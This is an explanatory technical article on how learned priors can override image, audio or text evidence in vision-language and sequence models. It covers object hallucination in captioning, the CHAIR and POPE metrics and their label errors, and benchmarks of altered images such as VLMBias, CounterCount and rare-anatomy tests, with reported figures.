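# When learned priors override input evidence in multimodal and sequence models

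## What does it mean for a learned prior to override the input?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also receives an image, so a user can ask it questions about a picture. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a VLM error. When shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible, the model often answers "2", which is right for almost any peacock but not for this one. Related errors occur in other systems that are meant to report on an input. Speech recognisers sometimes transcribe silence as a sentence, and translation systems sometimes produce fluent text unrelated to the source.

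In such cases, the suspected cause is usually a *prior*, which is what a model expects before it considers a particular input, based on regularities it learned from its training data. The *evidence* is what that input (an image, a recording, a source text) indicates about the correct output.

A model can get the leg count of an ordinary peacock right either by recognising the bird and recalling how many legs peacocks have, or by finding the legs in the picture and counting them. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary pictures cannot separate recalling from counting, because both give "2". The altered picture can separate them, because its *prior answer*, the one a model would give without the input, is two, while its *grounded answer*, the one the input supports, is three. A test item on which these answers differ is a *conflict item*. Wang and colleagues build others from diamond-shaped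 stop signs, animals in the wrong colours and objects in unusual poses, so the prior can be an expectation about how scenes are usually laid out as well as a fact that one could look up.

### From input to text

Most VLMs join a ready-made language model to a network that processes images. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. An *encoder* divides the image into small patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector. A small network called a projector converts the patch vectors into the format used for text tokens, so the language model receives the image as a series of extra tokens alongside the question.

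The language model acts as the *decoder*. It takes the image tokens and the question and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It writes one of them, usually a probable one, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the computation for the next. Each step therefore depends on a single quantity:

P(next token | input, text so far)

Many speech recognisers and translation systems have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns short slices of sound, or the words of the source sentence, into vectors, and the decoder writes the transcript or translation token by token.

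This quantity does not separate what is in the picture from what is usual. After the words "This peacock has", the token "two" is probable with or without a picture, and the image tokens have to make it less probable than "three". Each word the decoder writes also becomes context for what follows, so once it has written "two", the rest of the answer will tend to be consistent with that. Li and colleagues suspect that the prior has more influence than the image from the start, because the language model's training covers far more text than paired images and text.

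### How far evidence should move an expectation

Bayes' rule supplies a standard here, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning thus has a 7/12 chance, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). The rule is then one multiplication:

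posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose one bird picture in a thousand shows an extra leg, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A dim photograph contains a third leg-like shape. Such shapes are 100 times as common in pictures of three-legged birds as in pictures of two-legged ones, where a twig or a shadow can produce them, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The posterior odds are 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%, and two is still much the better answer. In a sharp, well-lit photograph, the likelihood ratio might be 10,000. The posterior odds would then be 10,000 to 999, a probability of about 91%, and three would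 be the better answer. The prior is the same for both photographs, and the better answer changes from two to three when the likelihood ratio exceeds 999.

Relying on a prior is therefore not a defect in itself. Even fairly strong evidence can leave a rare hypothesis unlikely, as a drug-testing example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* shows. If 3% of a population use heroin, and a test is positive for 95% of users and negative for 90% of non-users, a random person who tests positive has only a 22.7% chance of being a user. By the same logic, a speech recogniser should use context to identify a mumbled word.

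The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz thought that perception itself works this way. He held that the senses deliver only signs, which the mind interprets by rapid, unconscious inference (Wade, 2021, *Helmholtz at 200*). Human expectations can also override a clear stimulus. In the hollow-mask illusion, healthy viewers look at a face with its depth reversed and still see a normal face (*What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia*).

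Experiments can test whether models combine information as Bayes' rule recommends. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine language models on estimating length, location, distance and duration from text and images. Capable models often adapted as the rule suggests, but accurate models did not always do so. GPT-5 Mini had perfect accuracy on the text but combined the visual cues inefficiently. It seems safest to use the rule to evaluate models' answers, without assuming that they compute anything like it internally.

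### Which errors count as prior dominance

*Prior dominance* means that the output follows the prior even though the input is clear enough to determine a different answer. Answering "two" for the sharp photograph is prior dominance because the bird's three legs are clearly visible. The same answer is reasonable for the dim photograph, even if the bird did have three legs, because the image is too unclear to count them.

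Showing an input to people is a fairly good test of whether its evidence is clear enough. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) collected pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds, and the majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures, so the evidence in nearly all of them was clear enough.

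The definition also depends on which wrong answer the model gives. Alzahrani and colleagues class an error as biased only if it equals the usual number, so an answer of five legs for a three-legged bird counts as an ordinary miscount. Across the 16 VLMs they tested, 77% of the errors on altered pictures were biased, far more than one would expect from poor counting alone. The measure can still misclassify individual errors, because a model that overlooked one added leg and counted the rest correctly would also give the usual number.

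Some inputs do not contain the requested answer. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a group of questions that the picture cannot settle, such as what is inside a closed box, and the correct option is "unknown". A model could still use Bayes' rule to guess the most likely contents, but if its task is to report what the picture shows, it should not present that guess as an observation. A silent recording is a related and arguably clearer case, because silence is good evidence that nobody is speaking.

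*Hallucination* is a broader term that covers any output content the input does not support, whatever the cause. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides it into output that contradicts the source and output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Its example of a contradiction is a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, where the source text has 2019. Nothing obvious makes 2021 the expected year, so this hallucination is not a clear case of prior dominance.

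Ji and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. When a prior dominates, the output often meets one standard but not the other. The answer that a peacock has two legs is correct for peacocks in general but wrong for the picture, so a fact-checker who had an encyclopedia but couldn't see the picture would accept it.

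Misleading text in the prompt can cause the same wrong answers as a learned prior. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier benchmarks often put the false idea into the question. An example is the question "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" paired with a picture in which the cat is smaller. A model might wrongly answer "yes" because of what it has learned about mice or because of the wording. Vo and colleagues instead ask neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and first check that the models answer correctly about the unaltered subject. This makes an error on the altered picture much harder to attribute to the prompt or to ignorance of the animal.

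Text that a user supplies is itself evidence, and sometimes strong evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, paired pictures with passages that contradicted them: a clear blue sky, for instance, with a passage about a grey one. They then modelled each VLM's preference between the two answers as a sum on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

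preference = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

The prior was estimated by giving the model only the question, and each kind of evidence by adding only the passage or only the picture. A formula with only two fitted weights explained 69 to 86% of the variation in four VLMs' preferences on combinations of blur and garbled text that were not used to fit it.

On undamaged inputs, the passages carried 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the pictures, unsurprisingly, because a passage states its answer outright. Two of the models gave the pictures more weight than the text, yet one of them, Qwen3.5, still favoured the text on a set of real-world scenes. The behaviour that earlier work called "blind faith in text" can therefore be a response to stronger evidence rather than to a learned prior. Barua and colleagues measured the learned prior but did not vary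 it independently.

### Evidence lost and evidence unused

Suppose a model answers "two" to the sharp photograph. Li and colleagues separate two hypotheses about why. In *perception failure*, the evidence is lost before the model forms its answer, perhaps because the encoder discards the third leg, and the decoder falls back on the prior. In *utilisation failure*, the evidence is present in the model's internal states but does not determine the answer.

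Prior dominance describes how a model's output relates to its input, so either hypothesis could explain it. Perception failure also causes errors that need not involve a prior, such as misreading one small digit in a serial number.

A model's answer alone cannot show whether its encoder lost visual evidence or its decoder underweighted it, because both faults can produce the same probability in the weighted formula. In base-10 logarithms, prior odds of 1 to 999 are about −3 and a likelihood ratio of 10,000 is +4, so the sum is about +1, or odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the third leg. If a poor encoder passes on only enough detail for a likelihood ratio of 100, the evidence contributes +2, the sum falls to about −1, and the probability of the third leg is about 9%. If the encoder passes on everything but the decoder gives the visual evidence half its proper weight, the evidence also contributes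 +2 and the probability is the same.

An exaggerated prior would have a similar effect. If training has left the model with odds of a million to one against a third leg (−6), evidence worth +4 brings the sum only to −2, or about a 1% probability of a third leg, even when the evidence is given full weight. This is also a utilisation failure under the definition, because the evidence is present but the prior outweighs it.

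Both hypotheses have support. Li and colleagues accept earlier findings that encoders discard fine texture and small objects, which the standard remedy addresses by combining or improving encoders. For coarser properties such as colour and count, they favour utilisation failure, partly on internal evidence and partly because the image can also override the prior. Shown a picture of a red-skinned watermelon and told to ignore it, a model answered "red" when asked the colour of a watermelon's rind. A signal too weak to compete with the prior could hardly have that effect. However, the example only shows that the encoder preserved colour in that picture, not that it would preserve a detail such as a third leg in another.

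Wang and colleagues propose a behavioral test. They add solved examples with other animals to the prompt to make clear that the task is to count the visible legs. If the model then answers "three" for the peacock, it could evidently detect the extra leg all along. If it still fails, it more likely can't count legs in a picture, though the examples might have been too weak to overcome the prior.

The right fix depends on which hypothesis is correct. If the encoder never passes on information about the third leg, changing how the decoder chooses tokens can't restore it, and the model needs a better encoder or a sharper image. If the information is present but underweighted, changing the prompt, the decoding or the later training might be enough. The diagnosis may also vary with the property, since an encoder can easily preserve a large feature such as a leg while losing a small one such as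 a whisker.

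## Why do image captioning models name objects that are not in the picture?

Image captioning models sometimes name objects that are not in the picture, an error called *object hallucination*. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) compared several models and found that those that hallucinated the most objects tended to make errors that fitted the preceding words better than the picture. This suggests that a learned prior contributed, but it does not settle whether the models had enough visual evidence to avoid these errors. Those models are now obsolete, but their successors also hallucinate objects, and researchers still measure the problem with a score from that study, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance).

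### How CHAIR scores a caption

CHAIR requires a list of the objects in each picture, which Rohrbach and colleagues took from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined 80 kinds of objects and written several captions per picture. A program splits the model's caption into words, makes plurals singular, and uses a list of synonyms to match words to the 80 categories, so "player" counts as a person. A rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog.

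An object counts as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. Each source has gaps that the other fills. The outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people who write captions leave out much of what they see. CHAIR then gives two rates:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object ÷ all captions

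For a photograph of a woman on the phone, a model called Neural Baby Talk wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench, but the photograph has no bench. CHAIRi is 1/3 because one of the three mentioned objects is absent, and CHAIRs is 1 because the only caption contains an error. A second model, TopDown, left out the bench and scored 0 on both.

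On the standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an absent object, depending on the model. For almost every model, the most common absent object was a dining table, often named after the words "sitting" or "top". Models tended to name absent sinks after "kitchen" and absent beds after "laying".

The researchers also tested the models on a harder split of the data, in which pairs of objects that appeared together in the training captions did not appear together in the test captions. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%, and the rate of a simpler model, FC, rose from 15.4% to 21.3%. Neural Baby Talk's rate fell, but the comparison is unfair because it relied on an object detector that had access to the test pictures during training. One would expect the increases if the models relied on familiar pairings, though new combinations may also be harder to recognise.

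### Errors that fit the words and errors that fit the picture

A model might wrongly write "bench" because something in the photograph looked like a bench, or because people in captions often sit on benches. To tell these causes apart, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more models. One received only the picture and estimated the probability that it contained each kind of object. The *image consistency* of an error is the probability that this model assigned to the false object. The other model received only the caption so far and ranked the possible next words. *Language consistency* is 1 divided by the rank of the false word, so it is 1 for the top-ranked word and 0.1 for the tenth.

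One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the picture had no fork. The language model, given only the earlier words, ranked "fork" as the most likely next word, which gives a language consistency of 1. The image model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, so the error seems to come from language patterns rather than from the image.

The researchers then removed parts of TopDown in stages. In this experiment the full model put a false object in 10.8% of its captions. Without attention, the mechanism that lets a model weight some regions of the picture more than others, the rate was 14.2%. It rose to 25.7% when the researchers also replaced the spatial feature map, which records what is where in the picture, with a summary of the whole image. Two still simpler versions had rates of 25.7% and 23.6%. Errors resembled the image model's in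 the versions with fewer false objects and the language model's in those with more.

This is good evidence about where the false words came from, but weaker evidence that the models failed to use the visual information they had. Removing the spatial map deprives the decoder of visual evidence, and a decoder with little information about what is on a table can reasonably rely on what tables usually hold. Many of these errors could therefore be perception failures, in the previous section's terms. The image model also has priors. It can learn from its training pictures that surfboards go with beaches, so an error that fits the picture may still reflect a learned association between objects and scenes.

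The FC model's errors were more like the language model's early in training and more like the image model's by the end. Rohrbach and colleagues infer that captioning models learn to write fluently before they learn to use the picture.

### Why better scores often brought more false objects

Developers at the time judged captions mainly by their similarity to captions people had written. A caption with enough matching words can score well on such measures even if it names an object that is not in the picture. On one of them, CIDEr, the caption with the imaginary bench scored 0.87, while TopDown's accurate caption scored 0.54.

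Many developers also trained their models on CIDEr directly. After the usual training to predict the next word of human captions, a second stage rewarded models for the CIDEr scores of whole captions. This raised TopDown's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with a false object from 8.4% to 13.6%. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises hallucination too lightly. If a correct guess raises the score more than a wrong one lowers it, a model can score higher by naming objects that are likely to be in such a scene. Increases in hallucination were common, but FC's rate fell by a percentage point and another model's did not change.

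Larger models had the same weakness. In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested models that had first learned from millions of pairs of images and text, and about 10% of their captions still named an absent object. Training on CIDEr, which rewards guessing, did more harm on pictures with kinds of object that MSCOCO does not cover, where the models' expectations were less reliable. It raised the rate for VinVL Base from 21.2% to 32.1% on those pictures, but only from 10.0% to 10.9% on MSCOCO pictures. OFA Large improved slightly on MSCOCO and got worse on the unfamiliar pictures.

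A false object can also affect the words that come after it. Rohrbach and colleagues made a version of TopDown that could not name absent objects. Its captions matched the original's until the original named one, and the words after that differed in 47.3% of cases. The different words were not necessarily wrong, but the researchers saw one false object lead to another, as when a false cat was followed by a false chair.

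### What changed with long descriptions

The captions in the 2018 study averaged about nine words, but VLMs can write paragraphs. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found far higher hallucination rates in some early VLMs. When asked for a brief description, LLaVA named an object that was not in the image in 62.7% of its answers, and mPLUG-Owl did so in 76.8%. InstructBLIP's rate was only 3.4%, but its answers averaged fewer than eight words.

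Length alone can account for much of the difference between short captions and long descriptions in how often they name an absent object. Suppose each object a model names has a 5% chance of being absent from the picture, independently of the others. A caption that names three objects then has a 14% chance of including at least one absent object (1 − 0.95³), and a description that names ten has a 40% chance.

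In recent results, a high share of descriptions still name objects that are not in the picture. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) tested four VLMs on 500 MSCOCO pictures. The models always output the most probable next token, up to a limit of 512 tokens.

| Model | Descriptions with a false object (CHAIRs) | Object mentions that are false (CHAIRi) | CHAIRs without known miscounts | Mean length in tokens |
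|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0% | 14.0% | 49.4% | 118 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.4% | 7.6% | 26.6% | 188 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.8% | 9.5% | 46.0% | 402 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.0% | 11.0% | 46.4% | 437 |

Other groups that chose tokens in the same way got similar figures for LLaVA-1.5: 48.3% of descriptions in Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Not Blind but Silenced*, and 52.6% in Jeong, Choi and Yu (2026), *ReWEIGH the Evidence*. The per-object rates (CHAIRi) of the four models in the table are not very different from those of the 2018 models, which ranged from 5.4% to 12.9%. The comparison is rough, since the pictures and instructions differ, but it suggests that the newer models have more false objects per description largely because they name more objects. All four are small models with public weights, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

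Results on MSCOCO may also understate how often VLMs name absent objects, because developers often use the dataset in training. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) asked models to describe all the objects in a picture. Of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned, 18.7% were absent from the picture on MSCOCO, compared with 29.7% on street scenes from another dataset. For InstructBLIP, the share roughly doubled, from 10.4% to 22.1%.

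False objects tend to come late in a description. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, predicted whether an object was false from its position in the text alone. Averaged over six VLMs, a false object came later than a real one in about 80% of random pairings, compared with 50% by chance. The best of seven methods that use the model's own signals scored 81% on the same measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that models start to infer objects from those they have already named. Alternatively, models may name obvious things before small or half-hidden ones, which are harder to recognise.

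*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. In 5,000 descriptions by a small Qwen model, words for absent objects depended less on the image than words for objects that were present. If the model had usually mistaken one object for another, something in the picture would have prompted the wrong word, so that word would probably have depended more on the image.

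### What CHAIR misses

Some of the false objects in the table are mistakes by the scoring program. Wang and Lai found that it counts the colour "orange" as a fruit, reduces "seated" and "tied" to the nouns "seat" and "tie", and treats "no dog" as a mention of a dog. These miscounts made up 127 of the 440 hallucinations the program recorded for Qwen3-VL, but only 9 of 431 for LLaVA-1.5. A rule that worked for nine-word captions can evidently fail more often on the long descriptions that newer models write.

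CHAIR's fixed list of objects is a further source of error. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) notes that CHAIR can penalise a model for naming something that is in the picture but missing from the annotations. It also fails to penalise an invented lighthouse, because lighthouses are not among its 80 categories. *OVFact* (2025) reviews less restrictive alternatives, such as comparing the meanings of object names instead of matching them to a fixed list. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) points out that CHAIR does not measure errors in colour or spatial relations either. It would also miss the error in a caption that gives the three-legged peacock two legs.

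A model can lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. Qwen2.5-VL has the lowest rates in the table, but it mentioned only 70% of the annotated objects, compared with 79% to 80% for the other three models. *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) and other recent work therefore also report an F1 score, which combines the share of mentions that are correct with the share of real objects that the model mentions. The F1 score matters most when evaluating methods that aim to reduce hallucination, since some of them lower both CHAIR and F1.

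The wording of the instruction also affects how often a model names absent objects. Li, Du and colleagues gave LLaVA four similar instructions, such as to write a "short caption" or a "brief description", and CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. A CHAIR score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the instruction and length limit used.

### Objects that usually appear together

Li, Du and colleagues also examined which absent objects VLMs name. In four models, roughly half of these objects belonged to the ten most common of MSCOCO's 80 categories. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the absent objects named were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

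POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests this more directly with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". It uses 500 pictures with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. In one version the absent objects are chosen at random, in another they are the most common objects in the dataset, and in the "adversarial" version they are the ones that most often occur with the objects in the picture. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) gives the example of a question about skis for a snowboarding scene.

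The questions about present objects are the same in every version, so any difference in accuracy must come from the absent ones. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) report results for 17 models in *RePOPE*. InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "yes" for 4% of the random absent objects, 15% of the common ones and 24% of those that usually accompany what is in the picture. For Ovis2-8B, the figures were 1.5%, 5% and 9%. How common an object is accounts for much of the increase, and how often it appears with the objects in the picture adds to it. Questions about objects that usually appear together are imperfect conflict items. The scene suggests an object that the picture does not contain, but such objects can also look alike or hide one another.

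Many early VLMs did badly on POPE simply because they answered "yes" too often. LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version of the benchmark. A model that always answers "yes" is right half the time and has an F1 score of 67%, so a middling F1 score on POPE may not reflect any ability to detect objects.

POPE also inherits MSCOCO's labeling errors. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check all 500 pictures. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, often because MSCOCO's annotators had mistaken one object for another, such as a scooter for a motorcycle. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Problems were rarest for random objects and more common for objects that fit the scene, so some answers counted as co-occurrence errors were correct.

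The effect remains with the corrected labels. InternVL2.5-26B gave 111 false "yes" answers about random objects and an average of about 267 in the other two versions. The new labels do change the ranking of models, and InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth on F1.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) lets a model answer without a closer look when a single view of the picture seems sufficient. By the original labels, 234 of these quick answers were wrong. Correcting the labels made 137 of them right and removed another 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors.

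### When a model denies what it has just described

A model's answers about single objects can contradict its descriptions. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 pictures and then asked it about each object it had named. In about 10% of cases, it answered that the object was not there. Separate object detectors tended to agree with those answers, so the descriptions were probably wrong. A model with a good POPE score can therefore hallucinate more often in free description than the score suggests.

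Wang and Lai also asked models whether each object in their descriptions was in the picture, showing them only the picture and the question. The models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated. On LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, the probability of a "yes" was higher for a real object than for a hallucinated one in 90% to 95% of random pairings, so these answers were not just a habit of saying "no".

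In these cases the model had enough visual evidence to reject the object but named it anyway, which fits the definition of a utilisation failure. The text the model had already written seems to be only part of the reason, because the models' judgments became only slightly less accurate when Wang and Lai included it with the question. Writing a description may itself lead the model to name likely objects in a way that answering a direct question does not.

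The models still answered "yes" for the other 38% to 56% of their hallucinations. Some of these may be perception failures, and others may be real objects that the annotators missed. A strong prior could also produce the same wrong answer in both tasks, so asking the model again cannot separate these explanations.

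## How often do vision-language models report what is usual instead of what the image shows?

Pictures of altered familiar things, such as a dog with five legs, make clearer conflict items than questions about absent objects.

Vision-language models often give the usual answer when a picture of something familiar has been altered, but the rate depends on the models and on what was altered. On the VLMBias benchmark, leading models from early 2025 gave the usual answer about three quarters of the time. On CounterCount, a collection of pictures of familiar things with an unusual number of parts, 16 mostly newer models did so for 39% of the altered pictures. When a colour is altered, models usually report what the picture shows.

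### Earlier tests with altered pictures

HallusionBench (Guan et al., 2024) has 181 manually prepared pictures. VLind-Bench (Lee et al., 2025) has 2,576 pictures from an image generator and tests models in four successive stages before scoring their reliance on priors. Both ask yes-or-no questions. The best scores that Vo et al. list are 31.4% for GPT-4V on HallusionBench and 89.4% for the later GPT-4o on VLind-Bench. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) objects that such tests assume every model has the same priors.

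*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called ViLP. Each question comes with three possible answers and three generated pictures, and the correct answer changes with the picture. A model can answer correctly for one picture from its prior alone, but it has to use the image for the other two. People were almost always right, while GPT-4o scored 66.17%. The paper also introduces a training method, Image-DPO. *VTK-Bench* (2026) reuses ViLP's data to separate language priors from a bias towards text.

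By Vo and colleagues' classification, the prompts in all three benchmarks are biased, a problem that VLMBias avoids with its neutral questions.

### What VLMBias found

VLMBias contains 1,392 images in seven domains. For the animals, Vo and colleagues used a language model to list 100 well-known species and an image generator to draw each one from the side and then add a leg. They kept only pictures that clearly showed the extra leg, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also used generators to alter logos on cars and shoes. They drew the images for the other five domains with code. Every picture appears at three sizes.

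Before using the altered images, the researchers checked that the models knew the subjects. They showed five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) 66 unaltered images from six of the domains. All five scored 100% on naming the subjects and giving the usual counts, or the standard answers for optical illusions. The seventh domain consists of newly invented patterns, so there was no familiar version to check.

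On the altered versions, mean accuracy was 17.05%. The *bias rate* is the share of all answers that match the expected wrong answer, which the researchers fixed in advance:

bias rate = answers that match the expected wrong answer ÷ all answers

This differs from the share of errors that match it, which was 77% on CounterCount. Averaged over the five models, the VLMBias results were:

| Domain | What changes | Accuracy | Bias rate |
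|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | A changed stripe, circle or similar element | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Half of the images reverse the true answer | 50.87% | 49.05% |
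| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

Accuracy was 1.01% for birds and 2.50% for mammals. Vo and colleagues suggest it was lower for birds because their thin legs are harder to see. The models also scored lower on car logos (0.44%) than on shoe logos (17.57%), which take up more of the picture. Poor perception of small details may therefore account for some of the errors.

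The overall means combine results that are hard to compare. Half of the illusions are unaltered, and guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%. In the patterned grids, the misleading expectation comes from neighbouring cells in the same picture, so errors there do not show the influence of a prior as this reference uses the term. In the other five domains, which all involve counting parts of familiar things, mean accuracy was about 9% and the mean bias rate was about 87%.

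The models did badly even on yes-or-no questions. Across all domains, they were right for only 25.11% of altered pictures when asked questions such as whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs". When they were shown the original and altered animals side by side and asked whether the two had the same number of legs, they correctly said "no" only 11.76% of the time.

These errors are stable, so asking a model the same question again is unlikely to reveal the mistake. When the researchers ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on the whole benchmark, the models' most frequent answer to a question accounted for about 93% of their answers on average.

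### What triggers the usual answer

If recognising a subject leads a model to recall a number instead of counting, making the subject harder to recognise should improve accuracy. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. But correct answers replaced only about half of the usual answers that disappeared, and the share of other errors rose from about 7% to 27%.

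Besides changing the background, the researchers cropped the animal pictures, which hides much of the animal but may make its legs easier to see. Some of the gain could therefore come from clearer evidence rather than a weaker prior. In a narrower test on CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by only 4.3 points, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. Recognizing the subject seems to contribute to the errors, but probably by less than the larger gain in the earlier test suggests. Blurring cannot hide the subject completely, though, since a leg or a feather can reveal that it is a bird.

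Naming the subject should have the opposite effect. When Vo and colleagues printed a name such as "Adidas" above the picture, mean accuracy fell by 4.49 points. Putting the name in the question lowered average accuracy for two models by 4.75 points. The largest fall was on chess pieces, where o4-mini dropped from 44.10% to 15.62%. Accuracy on animals was already almost zero and did not change.

Alzahrani and colleagues found almost no difference on CounterCount when they replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal". The two results are compatible if a name matters mainly when the picture has not already triggered the model's prior. A photograph of a parrot may be enough to make the model predict the usual number of legs.

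Longer reasoning has a less consistent effect. Vo and colleagues grouped answers from o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 by the number of reasoning tokens used. As length increased, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. The researchers describe the drop in accuracy as overthinking, but they did not control the length, so the models may have reasoned longest about the hardest questions.

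Experiments that control whether a model reasons find that reasoning has small effects. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on in four models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about altered pictures rose by an average of 3.8 points, a useful gain that still left most of the errors in place.

### Rare anatomy in real images

Generated pictures of five-legged dogs are weak evidence of how often the problem arises with real images. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 VLMs on naturally occurring anatomical variants, including extra fingers, fused kidneys and hearts on the right side of the body. They used 200 photographs, X-rays and other scans, of which half show atypical anatomy and the other half typical anatomy. The questions, such as how many fingers a pictured hand has, require little medical knowledge.

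The models' mean accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on atypical anatomy. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the atypical images, at 43.9%, but it gave the typical answer for 49.1% of them. Three medical students averaged 83.0% on the same images and gave the typical answer for 11.7%. For patients whose two kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases.

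When Mayer and colleagues gave models an incorrect description of what was normal, the models did worse on typical images than on atypical ones. This result helps explain the original gap between the two, because if the atypical images had simply been harder to read, the models should still have done better on the typical ones. The experiment shows that an expectation can determine a model's answer, but it is weaker evidence about priors learned in training because the expectation came from the prompt.

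Perception failure may also contribute. The researchers found that image encoders produced only weakly separated vectors for typical and atypical versions of the same body part. However, they averaged the vectors for all the patches in an image, which could have hidden a small abnormality that the model did encode.

Models did not reliably identify the abnormality when asked whether anything was atypical. They classified most images as atypical, including most of the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained its answers best, but it mentioned the relevant variant for only 34.1% of the atypical images it classified correctly.

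In a small follow-up test on treatment decisions, three models were instead more accurate on atypical anatomy, apparently because they tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for those patients. A prior can therefore raise accuracy on rare cases if the question leads the model to expect the answer that is correct for them. Mayer and colleagues consider this result preliminary because it depended strongly on the questions and answer options.

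### Are the tests simply too hard or unclear?

VLMs are often bad at counting, so a wrong number doesn't necessarily come from a prior. Researchers can check by giving the same models a counting task without a misleading expectation. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on the altered animals in VLMBias but were almost always right on the animals in an unbiased version of the counting task.

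Counting ability also affects accuracy. Vo and colleagues tested whether a small LLaVA model could tell four plain rectangles from five, and it scored only 65.52%, where guessing would give 50%. On CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures was 69% when the correct answer was two, but 20% when it was seven or more.

Whether parts are removed or added also matters. Models gave the usual answer for 64% to 67% of CounterCount pictures with parts removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one. A model that overlooks the missing part would still rely on its prior.

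The generated animal pictures in VLMBias are clear enough for people when they have time to look. Vo and colleagues showed the pictures to 78 people for limited times. People answered correctly for 50% of the altered animals after 0.2 seconds and for 93.75% after two seconds. The share of answers that matched the usual count fell from 34.44% to 5%, so people also rely on expectations when they get only a glimpse.

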